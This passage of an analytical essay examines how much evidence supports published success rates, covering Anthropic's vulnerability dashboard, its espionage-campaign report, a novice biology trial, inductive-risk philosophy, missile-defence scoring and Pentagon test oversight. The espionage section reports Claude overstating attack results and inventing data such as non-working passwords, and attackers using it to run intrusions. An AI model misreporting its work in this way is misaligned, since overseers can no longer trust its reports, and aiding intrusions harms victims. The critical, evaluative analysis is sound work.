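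Multiplying 6,202 by 0.624 gives about 3,900, Anthropic's estimate of the severe faults in that set. So the April figure of "thousands" was probably right, although the estimate depends on the reviewed findings being typical of the rest.

A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives newer totals, as of 2 November, for findings of every severity by all its models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 37,966 |
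| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers responded to | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The firms reproduce each fault before they accept it, so an accepted finding has much better support than the model's claim alone. Anthropic divides 6,009 by 6,376 and calls the result, 94.2 percent, the "true positive rate". In the terms used for red-team judges, this figure is precision. A true positive rate would also require the number of faults the models missed, which the dashboard does not report.

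The 94.2 percent of findings confirmed as real is also a share of only the sixth that were reviewed. The share of all findings that are real could range from 16 percent, if every unreviewed one is false, to 99 percent, if every one is real. The true share is probably much closer to 99 percent, but Anthropic sends severe findings for review first, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The count of real faults also includes some that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

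Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic has reported, 63 percent went to maintainers without outside review. Some maintainers had asked for the unreviewed findings. "Acknowledged" on the dashboard means only that a maintainer responded. A repair is better evidence that a maintainer accepted a finding, and maintainers have repaired 12 percent of those reported. That is a minimum, because repairs take time and Anthropic doesn't hear about all of them. Several maintainers were so overloaded in May that they asked the company to slow down. Anthropic says that Mozilla, which could work directly on its own browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

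Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unrepaired fault without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash of each finding. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a slight change to the text produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not altered them. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, which makes it harder to hide mistakes. But a matching hash does not show that the fault was real, and the dates given for the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

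### The espionage campaign that outsiders could not check

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which attackers used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said it had validated "a handful of successful intrusions". The trade publication SC Media interprets this as three to five organisations, a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent.

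The report's best-known figure is that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, Claude handled several operations a second, which is strong evidence of automation because no person could have directed each one. But the pace alone does not yield a percentage, and Anthropic does not say whether it means 80 to 90 percent of the requests, the steps or the hours.

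Its two worked examples do allow a calculation in hours. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was between about 1 and 14 percent, excluding any time people spent building the attack software. A report from the news site Ars Technica, which the AI Incident Database's *Report 6647* reproduces, covers researchers who question the claim of 90 percent autonomy.

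Anthropic found that Claude often overstated the results of the attacks and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. A log in which Claude reports a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one occurred. Anthropic must have had better evidence for the intrusions it validated, but it does not explain what that evidence was.

The main complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont raised this in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. An article on the website Nspirement points out that without indicators, defenders can't tell whether the same campaign hit them. It contrasts this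 omission with a case where the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners published detailed indicators of Chinese espionage.

Publishing indicators would also have allowed a form of reproduction, because a victim who found the same traces would have independently confirmed part of the account. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. This helps the known victims, and a company has good reasons not to name them, but Anthropic could probably have published some technical traces without identifying them.

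SC Media also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the attackers and that no government agency had publicly corroborated the attribution. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks, now lists the campaign and describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is probably not independent confirmation. Anthropic holds the logs, so it is a good source for what the attackers asked Claude to do, but readers have to take its word for what happened inside the victims' networks and who was responsible.

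### A laboratory trial with novices

Fears that AI could help novices make biological weapons rest mostly on inference. Models do well on written biology tests, so people conclude that they would also help novices in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

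Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups' samples together, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used AI. The staff used instruments and DNA sequencing to determine whether each sample met the stated criterion. Each participant's outcome is therefore a confirmed result, unlike a judge's opinion of a written plan. The team lowered the required amount of virus after the trial, but before anyone knew which results belonged to which group.

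Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

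After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the model is right, is 0.74 to 2.62. (It has the same upper limit as the earlier interval by coincidence.) A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though no effect remains plausible.

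The group with AI also made more partial progress, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In cell culture, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups.

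The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

The models are also more than a year old. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the usual safety filters, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. A developer who wants to show that a 2026 model gives novices little help would need a new trial, with enough participants or easy enough tasks to produce more than nine successes.

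## How much evidence to require before publication, and who checks it

The biology trial produced only nine successes, and its researchers reported how little they could conclude from so few. Armies and AI companies often have no stronger evidence when they decide whether to announce a success rate. If they announce a rate that is too high, people will rely on a system that works less well than they think. If they withhold an accurate high rate, people may reject a system that could protect them. Philosophers call the chance of making either mistake inductive risk.

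### How sure is sure enough

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that the strength of evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Deciding how serious a mistake would be is a moral judgment, so Rudner concludes that scientists make moral judgments as part of their scientific work, and not only when they choose what to study.

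A simple rule for weighing the two errors makes the argument precise. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is therefore better when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, a claim should be accepted when it is more than 50 percent likely to be true. If accepting a false claim is 19 times as bad, the probability must be above 95 percent.

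Rudner was writing about the final decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that the same problem arises earlier, when researchers choose a method and classify their data. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of rat livers at least three times, and counted different numbers of tumours each time: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they took a majority vote.

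A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while treating them all as cancer will impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would help, but only partly here, because most of the borderline slides came from rats on the two higher doses, whose livers showed other signs of poisoning.

Anyone scoring an interception or a chatbot's reply has to decide how to count cases where evidence is missing. The Army faced this problem with engagements that left no crater, and the wing that flew the F-117 faced it with bombs that had no video.

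Moral values can affect how much evidence a scorer demands, because errors have consequences. But Douglas holds that they have no direct place in the case for a claim's truth, and wanting a missile to have been intercepted is not evidence that it was.

### Reporting only a probability

The best-known reply is that investigators should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considers a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor vaccinating a child needs to be very sure that it doesn't, while a vet vaccinating a pet monkey can accept more risk. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will set the wrong standard for one of them. It should give both the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide.

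Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability, such as 90 percent, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and so still has to make the moral judgment. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others, but he considered this one of the weightiest objections to his view. He also admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, that it would be hard to apply, and that it did not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability.

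Rudner's objection seems too quick, because a forecaster can think rain 70 percent likely without first accepting a separate hypothesis about that number. Douglas's point about classification is harder to answer, because the moral judgment may already have shaped the data used to calculate the probability.

Suppose an army engages 60 missiles. Good evidence confirms 40 kills and 8 failures, and leaves 12 engagements unresolved. If the scorers count the unresolved engagements as kills, the success rate is 52 out of 60, or 87 percent. If they count them as failures, it is 67 percent. An analyst who receives only the 87 percent figure can calculate a sound confidence interval for it and still unknowingly repeat the scorers' favorable assumption.

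Following Jeffrey, the scorers could give each unresolved engagement a probability of being a kill. At 50 percent each, the expected number of kills is 46, or 77 percent of the 60. This is better than forcing every case into "kill" or "miss", and it lets readers see a choice they would miss if given only the rate. But somebody still has to decide how long to search for craters, which sensor data to trust and what counts as a kill. Jeffrey's advice therefore works best if the publisher also releases the criteria and the individual scores, so that readers who weigh the errors differently can recalculate.

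### An interception rate and the shelters

Suppose 100 missiles are heading for a city. The government announces that its defences stop 95 percent of missiles, when the true rate is 80 percent. Residents who believe the government expect 5 missiles to get through, but 20 do. Overstating the rate by 15 percentage points means that four times as many missiles get through as residents expect.

A resident might consider staying in bed when the shelter was needed 50 times as bad as spending an unnecessary night in the shelter. By the formula, the resident should stay in bed only if the probability that it is safe to do so exceeds 50/51, or about 98 percent. Wartime evidence will seldom justify that much confidence. In the earlier example, where a poor search found no crater, the probability of a kill was 61 percent.

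The defence ministry may reasonably require less evidence than a resident does when it decides whether to buy more interceptors. If it wrongly rejects a good interceptor, the city loses protection, while buying a mediocre one loses money and some safety. Like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, the resident and the ministry need different amounts of evidence for the same claim, so one official verdict of "effective" cannot suit both.

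This harm occurs only if residents act on the announced rate. An inflated rate is less dangerous if the government orders everybody into shelters regardless of how well the interceptors perform. The rate will still mislead people who decide for themselves whether to take shelter, such as those who live far from a shelter or find the stairs difficult.

### An attack success rate and an unsafe release

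An AI developer makes the corresponding mistake when it underestimates how often attacks succeed. Suppose a company will release a model only if fewer than 1 percent of attacks get it to help with chemical weapons, and it measures 0.8 percent. If its judge misses 23.6 percent of successful attacks, as FAR.AI's did, and never counts a failed attack as a success, the true rate is 0.8 / 0.764, or about 1.05 percent, and the company will release a model that exceeds its limit.

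False alarms cause the opposite mistake. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of failed attacks, a measured rate of 1.2 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 0.9 percent. The company would then hold back a model that meets the rule.

The company can trade one error for the other by changing the judge's cutoff, such as the 7 out of 10 in the prompt-injection contest. A lower cutoff would catch more real successes but also flag more harmless replies. The extra work of having experts read what it flags is probably worthwhile for chemical weapons, but probably not for rude jokes.

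The people who set the standard of evidence often don't bear all the harm from getting it wrong. A company loses money when it delays the release of a safe model, while much of the harm from releasing an unsafe one falls on other people. If the company considers these two errors equally bad, it will release any model it is more than 50 percent confident is safe. Someone who considers an unsafe release 19 times as bad would require 95 percent confidence. An army that gets credit for a high interception rate has a similar incentive to accept weak evidence for it. Even if both are honest, outsiders may want someone else to set the standard, or at least to know what it was.

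### Secrecy, deterrence and morale

In wartime, a government may want to withhold a success rate or to round it up. The case for withholding is much stronger.

An enemy could use interception rates for each base and type of missile to decide where to aim and what to fire. It knows how many missiles it launched, but it may not know where they landed, especially if censors keep pictures of the craters off the internet. This risk is a good reason to withhold details while the fighting continues. The reason gets weaker as both sides change their weapons, and it is hard to apply to the Army's 1991 Patriot scores, which outside physicists were still asking to see eight years later.

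An army could reduce the conflict between secrecy and accountability by borrowing the method Anthropic uses for unpatched software flaws. It could publish a hash of its list of engagements and scores soon after each attack, and release the list itself years later. Anyone could then check the list against the hash to confirm that the army had not rescored any failures.

People who defend rounding up interception rates usually appeal to deterrence or morale. An enemy that believes few of its missiles will get through may decide not to fire them, or it may fire more. To land five warheads, it needs about 25 missiles against a defence that stops 80 percent, and about 100 if it believes the defence stops 95 percent. The exaggeration deters an enemy with 30 missiles but may provoke a larger attack from one with 300. The enemy may also have its own evidence from satellites or spies, in which case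 the exaggeration mainly misleads the defender's own public and leaders. President Trump's claim that a single interceptor works 97 percent of the time shows that the person who has to decide whether to risk a war can believe a mistaken rate.

Morale matters when people are under attack every night. The RAF's claims in 1940 were 55 percent too high, apparently through honest error, and they may well have encouraged the British public. But a commander who believed them would have thought the German air force was running out of aircraft much faster than it was. An inflated rate can also damage trust later, when residents compare it with the craters in their street.

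Rudner's argument is that scorers should consider the harm an error would do, because that harm can change how much evidence a claim needs. It does not justify rounding up a rate to prevent panic. Believing the higher rate would calm people whether or not it was true, so the calming effect is no reason to think it is true. A government that wants to avoid panic can publish less, or publish later, without publishing something false.

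When an army keeps test evidence secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a weakness from its enemy or from its voters. The usual solution is to show the evidence to an official body that neither buys nor operates the weapon.

### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, that body is DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing, including the failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. A letter from Democratic members of Congress to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the office is independent by law and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). According to the watchdog group POGO, it assesses whether weapons are ready for combat before they go into mass production.

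The office is independent of the services that buy weapons, but the defence secretary greatly influences its resources. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

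The size of the cut depends on whom one counts.

| Posts counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, according to Military Times | 94 | 46 | 51 percent |
| Civilian posts in GAO's table by area | 89 | 30 | 66 percent |
| Civilian posts in GAO's briefing, as the letter to Hegseth quotes it | 126 | 30 | 76 percent |

The letter also gives the reduction as about 74 percent. GAO's two figures for the earlier number of civilian posts differ, perhaps because only one includes administrative staff. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also shows a partial recovery, to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. Posts for space and strategic warfare fell from 14 to 3 and then rose to 9, while those for land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and then rose only to 5.

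The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that the reasons included programme cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3 to nearly 6, and was still almost 4 after staffing partly recovered.

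GAO concluded that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had too many programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. This is good evidence that the office can check less than before. The evidence for the risk to troops is weaker because it rests on the judgment of staff who had just lost colleagues. GAO did not identify such a weapon, although a shortage of testers also makes one harder to find.

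Some weapons may avoid the office's oversight. As of February 2026, it was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition, according to Senator Warren's office. Staff were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some testing requirements.

### What the public can still read

On 30 July 2026 the test office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, including its findings on the homeland missile defence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card, which requires a background check.

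The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is plausible for new reports, since a list of countermeasures a missile defence has not been tested against would interest an enemy. It is much less convincing for reports that had been public for years, because any foreign intelligence service could already have copied them. On 17 August POGO found that anyone who knew the addresses of the old files could still open them on the Pentagon's website, and it published an archive of them.

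The withdrawal also appears to break the law. One statute requires the office to give Congress an annual report that is unclassified and free of restrictions on sharing. Another, as POGO points out, requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. Officials also took the reports offline briefly after the September 2001 attacks, but they still gave paper copies to news organisations.

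GAO can examine secret evidence without answering to the defence secretary, as it did when it reviewed the Army's Patriot scores in 1992. But the public may not see what it finds. The Straits Times reported that defence officials blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter earlier in 2026, for the first time in more than 20 years. In September GAO completed a classified report on munitions shortages, and outsiders can see its title, number and date, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

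The evidence on missile defence is limited at each stage. The test office lacks the Army's Patriot data, GAO does not plan to assess how Patriot performed in the 2026 war, and the public no longer has easy access even to the test office's unclassified reports.

Congress has begun to respond with its defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job, although Senator Warren's office argued in August that the Pentagon was not complying. The House defence bill for 2027 has a section titled "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation", according to Bill Sponsor. The test office eliminated its senior deputy directors in the reorganisation, and GAO found that they had helped it deal with military leaders on a more equal footing.

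Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The letter's two lead signatories, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, are the senior Democrats on defence subcommittees and so are in line to chair them. As chairs, they would have more power to demand answers, but that alone would not restore the staff or the reports.

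### Checks on AI developers

AI has no equivalent of the Pentagon's test office, which has had legal authority for decades. Developers usually report their own tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Outsiders see only the tests the company chose to describe, in the detail it chose. This is one reason nobody can rank the four developers whose prompt-injection results VentureBeat compared.

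A reporting standard can make omissions easier to spot. STREAM, proposed in 2025 for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to explain what a test measured, how they graded it, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability and how the result affected their decisions. NIST's draft guidance asks evaluators to report statistical uncertainty. Both are voluntary, and both help readers judge how good a test was. But a company could follow both and still report a result that nobody outside the company had confirmed.

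In 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels for outside audits of AI companies, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers could tell from the level how thorough an audit was, which they can't tell from a bare statement that a model "passed an external audit." But like the Army's confidence grades for Patriot, the levels only rank claims and do not give a probability.

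An audit's reliability also depends on the auditor. The California bill AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report misconduct. Such a register can discourage bad auditors, but it doesn't give auditors access to a company's records.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, provides more evidence to a regulator than to the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose large-scale risks, including the model's evaluations and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers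 of general-purpose models only from August 2026, so its enforcement record is very short.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could watch tests as they happen, see the runs that never reach the system card and ask why someone changed a criterion, none of which a published document allows. But a company can withdraw a pledge more easily than it can escape a law, and even a law may not keep results available. The Pentagon's test office has had a legal duty to publish for four decades, yet its reports did not stay online. The value of embedded evaluators will also depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

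### Ways to publish an uncertain rate

The army with 60 engagements has 40 confirmed kills, 8 confirmed failures and 12 unresolved cases, all of which it believes were kills. It can describe this evidence in several ways.

| Format | What the army would publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases only | "We stopped at least 40 of 60 missiles" | Readers may mistake the minimum for an estimate |
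| Confirmed and claimed | "Of 60 missiles, we claim 52 kills and have confirmed 40" | Headlines may use only the 52 |
| Range | "We stopped between 67 and 87 percent" | Readers may mistake it for a confidence interval |
| No rate | "We engaged 60 missiles and cannot yet score them reliably" | The same words could conceal a bad result |

Publishing only confirmed cases protects readers from exaggeration, so it suits advice about shelters. It is less useful for comparing two defences, because one may leave more evidence than the other.

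Reporting confirmed and claimed kills side by side gives readers more information with almost no extra work. They can calculate both rates and see that the two counts differ by 12. The army should also report how many failures it confirmed. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the 8 missiles outside the claimed total are known to have got through or just left no evidence.

If the confirmed cases are right, the range of 67 to 87 percent covers every way the 12 unresolved cases could have turned out. It describes only the past engagements and does not allow for chance in future ones. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is about 53 to 78 percent if all 12 were failures, and about 75 to 94 percent if all were kills. A forecast for similar engagements should therefore run from about 53 to 94 percent, even assuming that the engagements were independent. GAO's range of 55 to 80 percent for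 the F-117 also describes past engagements, since it came from doubtful hits rather than from sampling.

If 50 of the 60 engagements were unresolved, the range of possible success rates could be so wide that publishing a rate would add nothing. The army should then publish the counts and explain what evidence is missing. It should do the same if it does not know how many missiles it engaged, because it cannot calculate a rate without that number.

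"No rate" can also mean that someone knows the rate but is withholding it. In 2024 the US Air Force said that 62 percent of its KC-46 tanker aircraft were fit to carry out a mission, well below its standard. Since 2025 it has declined to give the figure, according to Defense Daily's *No Word on Whether KC-46 MC Rates Have Improved Since 2024*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rate has improved or got worse.

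Publishing only in good months also inflates the average of the published rates. Suppose a defence faces the same number of missiles in each of three months and stops 90, 80 and 70 percent of them. If the army announces only rates of 80 percent or more, the published average is 85 percent, while the true average is 80. An army or company can avoid this by committing in advance to a publication schedule and format. It could still delay details that would help an enemy, but it would have to announce the delay.
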